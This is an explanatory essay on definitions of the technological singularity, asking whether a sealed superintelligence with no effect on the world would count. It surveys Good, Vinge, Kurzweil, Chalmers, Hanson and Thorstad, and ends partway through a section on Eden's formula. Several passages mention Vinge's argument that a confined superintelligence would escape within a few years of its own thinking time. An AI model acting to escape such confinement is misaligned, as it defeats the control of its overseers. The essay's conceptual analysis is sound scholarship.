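# Would a superintelligence that changed nothing count as the singularity?

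## The question and its terms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines overtake human intelligence and human history changes course as a result. Writers use the word for the arrival of a mind far smarter than any human, for a runaway process in which such minds build still smarter ones, and for a break in human affairs after which the old patterns of life no longer hold. In most forecasts, all three happen together or nearly so. In theory they could occur separately, as in the imaginary case of a superintelligence that changes nothing.

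If a machine far more intelligent than any human ran in a sealed room and nobody outside learned anything from it, people would go on doing the same jobs, dying of the same diseases and arguing about the same things. Whether the singularity would have happened depends on whether the term refers to the existence of such a mind or to a change in human history. The founding texts can be cited for either reading, sometimes from the same page.

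"No effect" cannot be literal, since any running computer draws current and warms the air around it. Here it means that the machine affects human affairs no more than an ordinary server of the same size would. The description also leaves open how the machine became so intelligent. Its builders may have found the design in one step, or they may have started a modest program that then rewrote itself through many generations in isolation. Only some definitions of the singularity depend on that difference.

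### How the word came into use

The idea of a break in history is older than the idea of a superhuman machine. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later predicted, without relying on the invention of a thinking machine, that technological progress would come to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

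In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by growing without bound. Ulam (1958) applied the term to history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

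This is weak evidence for von Neumann's exact words. Ulam did not date the conversation or put the sentence in quotation marks, and when he sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline (Ulam, 1957). Retellings tend to make the wording sound more certain. For example, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter on the competing definitions, gives the remark as what von Neumann said. In any case, the remark is about technology in general and does not mention a superhuman machine.

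The statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of a machine that designs its own successor. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined reaching it in stages. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. At that stage Good expected "an explosive development in science", meaning progress far faster than in any science before. Medicine would advance greatly every month. Overpopulation and unemployment would follow, and the machines would have to offer political and economic advice to compensate for the problems their existence had caused. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

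The explosion in that essay is in science, and patients and workers feel its effects. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described an explosion in the intelligence of machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

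That conclusion holds only if the machine's inventions reach people. If the machine were sealed in a room, people would still have all of their inventing to do. Good had no reason to notice this condition, because he expected the social consequences to follow directly. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces his line that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way".

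Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, connected Good's machine with Ulam's word, "singularity". In a 2001 interview included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he said he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in the piece that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that when this happened human history would have reached "a kind of singularity" and the world would pass far beyond human understanding. In the 2001 interview he also distinguished his view from von Neumann's. Both expected technology to make the future unknowable, but Vinge thought the fundamental reason was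 that technology would create something smarter than a human.

Vinge's longer statement came ten years after the *Omni* piece. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the text of a symposium talk better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opened with the forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. These are two events separated in time, but Vinge did not clearly distinguish them when he named the singularity. He first used "this event" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He then described the consequences: much faster progress, still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales, and the loss of all the previous rules. After that, he wrote that it was fair to call "this event" a singularity, so the term could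 refer to either the creation of the mind or the collapse of the rules.

The reason Vinge gave elsewhere for choosing the word fits the collapse better. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he spoke of the end of the human era and said he called it a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 1993 talk he considered a confined machine, but he judged confinement impractical and so never had to say how he would classify a successful case.

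The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In a passage that Transpolitica quotes, he describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Of these writers, Kurzweil comes closest to defining the singularity by historical change rather than by the machines themselves. But machines are still part of his account. Fisher and Severini report that he dates the singularity to the mid-2040s and characterises it as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence.

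Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each expected superhuman intelligence and upheaval as parts of one development, so none of them needed to say which would count as the singularity if it came without the other. Later definitions also combine the two. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction defines the singularity as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, "especially" the point at which artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) outpaces human intelligence. It also includes the transition to posthumanity. The "especially" works as long as AI that outpaces human intelligence always transforms society. The Transpolitica chapter is more explicit and sets four conditions: a radical discontinuity in human history, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans to trigger it, a duration of perhaps a decade at most, and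 outcomes that nobody can practically foresee. Yet its first sentence describes the singularity simply as the anticipated creation of artificial general intelligence, a definition that the machine in the sealed room would meet.

### Intelligence and the two explosions

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated loose, moderate and very strict senses of "singularity" and set out a scale of machine intelligence. Artificial intelligence, or AI, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is far more intelligent still, say at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The machine in the sealed room is a superintelligence in this sense, while a machine that narrowly beat the best human minds would only be AI+.

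The scale requires that one system can have more intelligence than another. Chalmers admits that someone might deny this, either because no single property deserves to be called intelligence or because nobody can measure and compare the relevant properties. He assumes, for simplicity, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system. Without such an assumption, the test case is hard to state, because "far more intelligent than any human" would have no clear meaning.

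Chalmers also stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. He does this to avoid disputes over whether machines have real understanding or consciousness. Intelligence in this sense is a capacity, which can exist without being used or affecting the outside world. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and likewise a machine can be able to solve problems that defeat every human even if no one outside ever gives it one. Chalmers does say that systems with superintelligent outputs will have "a transformative impact on the rest of the world", but this is a forecast about what such systems would do, and his definition doesn't depend on it.

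He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid climb to superintelligence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The mechanism comes from Good, who argued that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one better than any humans could have designed. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

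A speed explosion is a different process, in which the machines get faster. Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) and takes a compact version from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996). Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines as able as human engineers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes them one year, then six months, then three, and the total never passes a fixed limit:

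2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent, because machines could become more intelligent without becoming faster, or faster without becoming more intelligent. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach even one human insight after the equivalent of a thousand years. Chalmers accordingly does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

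Gains in speed and intelligence compound when combined. In Chalmers's illustration, each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, and slightly less than four calendar years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent. If the pattern held forever, both quantities would pass every finite level before the four years were up, which would be a singularity in something like the mathematician's sense. Physics presumably forbids that, but Chalmers thinks the process could still carry speed and intelligence far past the human range. The arithmetic does not involve people outside the room, though the machines inside would need to get their faster hardware from somewhere.

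### Four questions that run together

The question here is whether the sealed machine would count as a singularity. People arguing about it go wrong most easily by answering one of three related questions instead: whether such a case is possible, whether it would stay without effect, and whether it would matter. These bear on the main question in different ways, but none of them settles it.

Perhaps nobody can build a superintelligence, or nobody can build one inside a sealed room. The case would then never come up, but it could still clarify what "singularity" means, as impossible cases often do in philosophy. The definition would matter less in practice, though, and a reader might fairly ask why anyone should refine a concept for circumstances that cannot arise.

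Vinge doubted that a superintelligence could be confined. He argued that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out within a few years of its own time. If he is right, every superintelligence eventually disturbs human affairs, so defining the singularity by the existence of such a mind and defining it by the upheaval pick out the same histories, except for the interval before the escape. The two definitions still differ in meaning, and the fact that a machine would eventually escape does not show that it fails to count as a singularity before then.

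A superintelligence might also change little without being sealed off. Fisher and Severini divide writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect its continued development to alter society profoundly, and a mixed group of "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They point out that the question of whether artificial general intelligence would transform society comes before the question of whether the transformation would be good or bad, and that public debate routinely skips the first question. Some skeptics could grant that an unconfined superhuman machine might one day exist and still expect it to change much less than its builders hope.

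Importance is the last related concept, and the easiest to build into the meaning of "singularity" without noticing. Chalmers writes that a singularity, if there is one, will be "one of the most important events in the history of the planet". By "singularity" he means an intelligence explosion, so he is making a claim about intelligence explosions, which someone could reject while accepting his definition. An event can also be enormously important without being a singularity, as a nuclear war would be. The sealed machine might matter too, to itself if it has experiences, or to anyone who worries about what happens when it is unsealed, but that alone would not make it a singularity.

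The literature contains at least five tests for whether a superintelligence that changed nothing would count as the singularity, and a single author often uses more than one. The names below are for convenience.

- The existence criterion: a singularity has happened once a smarter-than-human intelligence exists.
- The explosion criterion: a singularity is an intelligence explosion, wherever it takes place.
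- The transformation criterion: a singularity requires a radical change in human affairs.
- The prediction criterion: a singularity is a point beyond which human models of the future fail.
- The visibility criterion: people must notice a singularity, or at least be in a position to observe it.

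## Definitions met by a superhuman mind or by its self-improvement

The existence criterion and the explosion criterion concern only the machine, so a superintelligence can meet either without people outside the room noticing or feeling any effect. But one that never improved itself would meet only the existence criterion.

### The existence criterion

The Singularity Institute once defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists this definition among nine meanings from the literature. He treats the emergence of superintelligence and the intelligence explosion as separate meanings, and warns that writers often conflate things that would probably happen together but need not.

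A simple growth model in Sandberg's survey shows how one kind of definition could be met without the other. Human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. The machines overtake people at time t = (X − a)/b, but their progress doesn't speed up at that point. It might look like a sudden leap to people, who are more sensitive to differences around the human level than to differences between two very limited machines. No machine in the model has to improve itself, because human engineers could add the same increment every year until the machines were ahead. That would meet the Singularity Institute's definition without an intelligence explosion.

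Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses the term "weak singularity" for the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In a strong singularity, machine intelligence approaches infinity within a finite time. Kendiukhov's model contains both. As long as people do the engineering, AI improves at a rate that depends on human intelligence, I, and on its own current level, A:

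dA/dt = kIA,

where k is a constant. This is exponential growth. Once A reaches I, machines take over the engineering and A takes the place of I:

dA/dt = kA².

A quantity that grows in this way becomes infinite at a definite date. For illustration, Kendiukhov supposes that human intelligence is 100 times the current level of AI and that AI doubles every 18 months. The weak singularity then comes after about ten years, and the strong one a little over two years later. These dates are not reliable forecasts, because the calculation uses processor performance as a proxy for intelligence, but they separate two events that a looser account would treat as one. If machine progress stopped for good during those two years, only the weak singularity would happen.

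AI can also improve itself without reaching a strong singularity. If the growth rate depends instead on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, AI passes the human level and keeps growing faster than exponentially, but its intelligence remains finite at every date. Kendiukhov writes that the singularity will never arrive in this case, but that is true only of a strong singularity.

Kendiukhov also holds that if a strong singularity happens, every other kind does too. This is right for any definition that sets a level of machine intelligence, since a quantity heading for infinity passes every level, but it does not follow for definitions based on human affairs. Kendiukhov says the impact on technology and the economy would "obviously be huge", but the basic model leaves out the economy, so its equations would be the same for a machine that nobody could reach.

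Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, a paper about the idea that AI might one day remove all uncertainty from the law, lists three things people have meant by the general term "singularity": AI that reaches human intelligence, AI that surpasses it and becomes superintelligent, and an intelligence explosion in which AI generates further intelligence. A definition could require any one, any two or all three of these, which makes seven combinations, none of which mentions a change in human life. A superintelligence that arrived without an explosion would satisfy the three combinations that leave the explosion out and fail the four that include it.

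Eliot then settles for human-level AI because people could copy it all over the world, so it might do as much good or harm as a superintelligence. This reason depends on the AI's effects, but effects are not part of the definition. A single human-level machine in a locked room would meet the definition even if nobody could copy it.

Kurzweil requires much more. *Technological singularity*, an archived Wikipedia article, quotes him as saying that earlier advances in computing "will not represent the Singularity" because they do not yet amount to "a profound expansion of our intelligence". For him, the singularity comes only when machine intelligence significantly exceeds all human brainpower combined. One machine might be far more intelligent than any single person and still fall short of that total. The word "our" also raises doubt about whether a sealed machine of any size would count, since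 it would not expand the intelligence of anyone outside.

The singularity entry in the wiki on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, used to give a range of meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. One revision cut it to a single sentence, which defined the singularity as the point where recursively self-improving AI becomes dramatically more intelligent than humans and the future becomes unpredictable. A later revision restored the old wording, which also appears in the copy on the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI safety research. Because the restoration was a return to earlier text, it is poor evidence of a trend towards the existence criterion. According to the restored entry, LessWrong mostly uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion.

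The entry borrows its structure from Yudkowsky (2007), who divided singularity discussions into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (a limit on what people can foresee) and the intelligence explosion. None of the three defines the singularity simply as the existence of a smarter-than-human mind.

### The explosion criterion

Chalmers describes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever more rapid technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the core sense, which lies between them, an intelligence explosion occurs through Good's mechanism, whether or not the machines also get faster or anything becomes infinite. He uses the word only in this sense.

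No physical machine, sealed or not, could meet the very strict sense. The loose sense covers much more than machine intelligence, and presumably requires consequences outside the room. Whether the sealed machine meets the core sense depends on how it became so intelligent.

Chalmers's argument that an intelligence explosion will happen has three premises. Each is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning provided that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

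**There will be AI.** Chalmers expects human-level machines within centuries. His main reason is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should produce it much faster. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers gives this second argument a lesser role, because intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, and any beings who consider the question must come from a planet where it did evolve.

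**If there is AI, there will be AI+.** This step should take decades at most. It depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which engineers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, because a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Chalmers thinks that machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible, and that researchers working with emulated brains would find an extendible method before long.

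**If there is AI+, there will be AI++.** This is a more careful version of Good's argument. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system AIₙ creates a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that exceeds it in intelligence by at least δ, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. With an increase of 10 per cent per generation, reaching that level would take 49 generations.

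The weak point is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose it fails, and a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would improve forever without becoming superintelligent, because they would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond where they began.

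Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that the steps in Chalmers's sequence might shrink in this way. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because every step must be at least δ. This answers the formal objection, but the premise that each system can take another full step is still in doubt. Chalmers supports it by arguing that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, as between Alan Turing and an average person. He has no proof of the premise, and he concedes that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on it.

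Chalmers's paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++, although the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers refused to define them when he gave the argument as a talk. The paper also offers a version for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. H is a capacity people care about, and it rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. Human concerns affect only which capacities are worth following, so an explosion in scientific reasoning would qualify even if no scientist ever saw the results.

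Chalmers concludes that "There will be AI++", which requires only that a superintelligence exist. This would be true if someone stumbled on one tomorrow and no machine ever designed another. Muehlhauser (2012) also specifies how superintelligence would arise, claiming that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI "will follow via an intelligence explosion". Chalmers's definition of a singularity includes this route too. In his 2012 reply, he remarks that most of the science fiction under discussion concerns merely greater-than-human intelligence, which "falls short of a full singularity".

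A definition can require a mind to improve itself without requiring it to affect anybody. Someone who holds such a definition can deny that a superintelligence in a sealed room is a singularity if it never improved itself, but would have to accept that a singularity had taken place if the same machine had gone through an intelligence explosion in that room. Chalmers accepts this, since he uses the term "leakproof singularity" for an explosion in a simulated world from which nothing gets out. Sandberg likewise allows a singularity to be local, meaning a leap in the capability of one entity or a small group rather than a change in the whole economy.

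Some definitions require both a superhuman mind and self-improvement. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) report in *A World of Views* that "singularity" usually means artificial intelligence surpassing human intelligence and shortly afterwards augmenting itself far beyond it. A superintelligence that did not improve itself would meet only the first condition.

### Machines near the boundary

A machine that people build already superintelligent meets the existence criterion on the day it starts running, but it fails the explosion criterion because people made it and it has made nothing more intelligent than itself. Such a case is plausible. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that a sudden transition to superintelligence need not involve self-improvement. It reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce big enough leaps before self-improvement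 does.

An explosion is an event, so whether a machine came out of one depends on its history. If a second room contains an identical program that reached the same state through fifty generations of self-improvement, only that program would have come out of a singularity. This verdict may seem odd, since the two machines could do exactly the same things, but identical objects can have different pasts. An artificial island, for example, might match a volcanic one rock for rock without an eruption having formed it.

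Under Chalmers's definition, there is also no singularity if a machine could design a better successor but does not. He sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and this machine lacks the manifestation. It is still superintelligent, because intelligence in his sense is a capacity. He admits that it is not always clear whether circumstances stop a system from using a capacity or mean that it never had the capacity, and he gives limited resources as an example. A superintelligence running on one computer with no spare memory could be described either way, but in both cases the mind exists and no explosion has happened.

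A machine that improves itself by one small step and then stops is harder to classify. If an AI+ narrowly ahead of the best human minds raises its own intelligence by 10 per cent and goes no further, there has been a weak singularity and some self-improvement, but no rise to superintelligence and so no explosion. If the machine was already a superintelligence before the step, there is still no explosion, because one small gain is not a series of generations. The process becomes an explosion somewhere between one such step and the 49 that lead to a hundredfold increase, but there is no obvious step at which to draw the line.

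The required pace is vague too. The economist Robin Hanson objected that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ even without an explosion. Chalmers answered that this leaves out time, because three IQ points a decade is only 90 points in three centuries, which is enough for AI+ at best. By the same reasoning, a sealed program that took ten thousand years to become superintelligent would not have undergone an intelligence explosion, though it would end up with the same abilities as one that took a week. Veitas and Weinbaum prefer the term "intelligence expansion", which covers both cases.

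Chalmers seems comfortable with borderline cases. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, through greater speed and numbers alone, and calls this "something quite close to a singularity".

Under his definition, an explosion has to end in superintelligence, so whatever meets the explosion criterion also meets the existence criterion. This would not hold for Eliot's broader idea of AI that generates further intelligence, because a program could improve quickly from a mouse's intelligence to an average person's and stop there.

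### Engineering and history

Readers who know the word "singularity" from Ulam or Kurzweil may feel that both criteria miss the point. Ulam wrote of a singularity in human history, but a machine could meet either criterion without changing that history. On their view, the criteria reduce the singularity to a fact about engineering, like the first computer to exceed some speed. Other definitions do include historical change. AISafety.info includes a radically changed world in its definition, and the first of the four conditions in the Transpolitica chapter is a break in human history.

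In his 2012 reply, Chalmers recalls an early fascination with the idea that all of human history might come together at one point, which he then considered essential to a singularity. He regrets a little that later writers have paid less attention to this idea, although his own definition does not include it.

The existence criterion also loses the mathematical sense of "singularity". In Sandberg's linear model, machines overtake people where a sloping line crosses a flat one, and there is nothing unusual about either line at that point. The explosion criterion keeps more of the metaphor because the curve of machine intelligence bends sharply upwards, but that curve no longer describes human history.

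A defender of these definitions can reply that they keep the cause separate from its consequences. Vinge wrote that the creation of superhuman intelligence would be the "precise cause" of the coming change. It is easier to ask what a cause will do if its name does not already include its effects. Seismologists, for example, rate an earthquake's magnitude by the energy it releases and its intensity by how hard it shakes a particular place, so they can describe a powerful earthquake under an empty ocean without contradiction. Chalmers can likewise claim that AI++ would have an enormous impact on the world, and others can dispute it. If "singularity" meant the impact, the claim that a singularity changes the world would be true by definition and would provide no information about machines.

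This is a good reason to have separate terms for the cause and the consequence, but a much weaker reason to use "singularity" for the cause, which already has the names "superintelligence" for the mind and "intelligence explosion" for the process. AISafety.info separates cause from consequence just as well by using "intelligence explosion" for the process and "singularity" for a time of extremely fast progress that radically changes the world. A writer who follows Chalmers instead will need another word for what Ulam described.

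## Definitions that require a break in human affairs

Ulam remembered von Neumann speaking of a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Human affairs do continue while the superintelligence stays sealed in its room, so by this definition no singularity has happened, however intelligent the machine is. Some other definitions that require more than a superintelligent machine are harder to apply, either because they describe the break in terms that a confined machine might partly meet or because they concern what people can predict or see rather than how they live.

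### Changes in human life

Kurzweil's definition, like Ulam's, excludes the sealed machine. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, he expects the singularity to change the concepts that give meaning to people's lives, "from our business models to the cycle of human life, including death itself". He also expects the transformation to be irreversible, which people could confirm only afterwards. If the keepers opened the room for a year, and people then destroyed the machine and gave up everything it had taught them, life would have changed radically for a while, but the episode would not meet his definition.

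*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) adds a time limit. It defines the singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs come very close together and drive "a fundamental shift in the human condition" within a span that matters to an individual lifetime. The sealed machine could make all of the breakthroughs in that time, but they would not shift the human condition because nobody outside would have them.

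Sandberg lists a related meaning, in which the singularity is a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to the step from single cells to many-celled animals. In such a shift, separate units become parts of a larger system that coordinates them, and they often come to depend on it. A superintelligence that changed nothing would coordinate nobody, so it would not have brought about such a shift.

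Writers disagree about how large the change must be. Transpolitica reports that Singularity University, a teaching organisation, uses the word for the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. Even this definition, which requires very little change, excludes the sealed machine, because a technology that nobody can use does not disrupt anything.

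Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for expecting a singularity is weak, but he first carefully describes one as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. His definition has three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a discontinuity that results from the growth. The quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, so it could grow at an accelerating rate inside the sealed room even if no one outside ever heard from the machine. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, the quantity first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by month 17.9, and approaches infinity at month 18.

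The sealed machine does not meet the definition's requirement of a discontinuity in human affairs. Thorstad takes this to require that growth continue until artificial agents far more intelligent than people are firmly in control of human destiny. He finds that most advocates have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. A machine could reach that level in a sealed room while controlling only its own memory.

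Thorstad's remark about our fate is less strict. Suppose the keepers can open the door, and that opening it would lead either to paradise or to extinction. Human fate then arguably depends on how people interact with the machine even before anything happens, much as it has depended on how governments handle nuclear weapons in years when nobody fired one. On this reading, a superintelligence that has changed nothing might count as the singularity, but only if people could reach it. His stronger wording about control suggests that he did not intend this reading.

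The abstract of his paper defines the singularity hypothesis only as the claim that machines able to improve themselves will soon surpass an ordinary person's intelligence by several factors of ten. It doesn't mention history. That claim could come true in the sealed room, and the result would count as the singularity under the abstract's definition but not under the introduction's.

### Changes in economic growth

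Hanson (1998) measures the break in economic output. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* describes a world economy with two modes. In the familiar slow mode, human impatience limits growth, because people demand a return for postponing what they could enjoy now. In the fast mode, the world's wealth limits investment. The singularity of the title is a switch from the slow mode to the fast one.

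Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he called a singularity "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and argued that such departures had happened before. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Once some of them took up farming, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and industry brought the doubling time of world output down to about 15. Each change was complete in less time than the previous economy had needed to double once. If the next one speeds up growth by a similar factor, between 60 and 250, output will double in somewhere between three weeks and three months. (The article gives a week to a month, which doesn't fit a starting point of 15 years.)

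A sealed machine adds nothing to these totals beyond the cost of building and running it. *Singularity, part 2*, a Foresight Institute essay that builds on Hanson's figures, proposes measuring the singularity by the growth rate of the world economy. It sets aside "local improvements that don't significantly impact the total", on the grounds that intelligence makes a difference only by getting useful work done. Its comic example is a toaster that composes an annotated Korean translation of the Bhagavad-Gita while it warms the bread, an extraordinary feat that would leave the economy unchanged.

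Defining the singularity by economic growth also changes when it begins. Hanson mentions people who imagine a single machine improving itself unnoticed within a week and then taking over the world. The singularity happens during that week on the explosion criterion, but on Hanson's measure it cannot begin until the machine's work starts to change the world's output.

### Predictions that fail

Vinge's definition is harder to apply, because the event he named in his 1993 talk could be either the creation of superhuman minds or the upheaval that follows. Just after naming it, he calls it "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which fits the upheaval better. But he soon adds that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", which sounds like the creation of the minds. Without it, he explains, there would be only a "glut of technical riches, never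 properly absorbed". This makes superhuman intelligence necessary for a singularity, but doesn't show that it is enough. Later in the talk he names a different essence, "the intellectual runaway", which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion.

One phrase in Vinge's talk supports counting the sealed machine as a singularity. After arguing that confinement is impractical, he asks how bad the post-human era could be if the Singularity cannot be "prevented or confined". Nobody could confine an upheaval in human affairs to a room, so "Singularity" here seems to mean the machine or its runaway growth. But Vinge uses the phrase only in passing, and his sentence about old models is the closest the talk comes to a definition. If that sentence is the definition, the sealed machine has the essential ingredient of a singularity but is not one unless somebody's models fail.

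If a superintelligence touches nothing, people can forecast wages, elections and harvests as accurately as they could have without it. They cannot forecast what the machine will think of next, but that does not make the rest of the future harder to predict. In his essay on the three schools (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007), Yudkowsky sets out the strong form of Vinge's view. On this view, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at its level. Likewise, to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that intelligent, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. That conclusion follows only if the machine's actions will shape the future. If Deep Blue played against itself in a locked cupboard, nobody could predict its moves, but people could predict everything else as well as before.

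A failure of prediction can also mean that a well-informed person loses the grounds for trusting forecasts, even if the forecasts all come true. The keepers know about the machine and cannot be sure that it will stay sealed, so they should have less confidence in their long-range forecasts. By this definition they have reached a singularity, but a neighbour who has never heard of the machine has no such reason for doubt and has not reached one. If a singularity requires forecasts to go wrong, neither of them has lived through one.

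The science fiction writers in Vinge's talk were in a similar position to the keepers, but decades in advance. They felt "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not imagine what would follow the creation of a superhuman mind. The world they could not imagine might be transformed or ordinary. Defining the singularity by this inability to imagine the future would let the sealed machine qualify, but the definition would have a serious drawback, because a convincing hoax about such a machine would qualify too.

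Vinge's 1983 comparison with a black hole has also been used in a different way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Elon Musk as saying in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that June that humanity was already past it. The paper explains the event horizon as a point of no return. People can pass such a point even if they can foresee what follows, as when a boat goes over a waterfall and everyone can see where it will land. If the keepers can still cut the power to the sealed machine, they have not passed a point of no return.

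### How the three schools divide

Yudkowsky's other schools treat the sealed room differently from the event horizon school. The accelerating change school's core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect only as much change as they have already seen will underestimate what is coming. The strong version adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can forecast when AI will arrive. A sealed superintelligence might appear on the predicted date, but it would feed nothing back into the technology outside, where change would continue at its existing pace.

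The core claim of the event horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that this will create a future stranger than most science fiction. A superintelligence sealed off from the world would not create that future.

The intelligence explosion school relies on Good's feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to about ten in total, counting itself, and the process would die out. If the average is above one, the process can keep growing until it reaches physical limits. All of this could happen inside the room if the hardware allowed it. This is the only school that can easily accept the sealed machine as a singularity, provided the machine improved itself.

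Yudkowsky, however, offered his schools as claims about what will cause what, not as tests for applying a word. He complains that many definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions, such as an old one that defines it as the time when technology develops fastest. Read this way, the event horizon school predicts that creating a more intelligent mind will make the future strange. If someone created such a mind and the future stayed ordinary, the prediction would be false.

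He also warns against mixing the schools, because their strong claims tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099 is forecasting a future that the event horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. A definition that combined the strong claims of all three schools would be hard to apply to any machine, whether or not it was sealed off.

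### Eden's formula

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for the think tank Sapience Project, gives the formula singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. Eden claims that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century contains all three. He explains in a footnote that an earlier definition by him and his colleagues left out superintelligence because they took it to be implied. Thorstad bases his own three parts on earlier work by Eden and colleagues.

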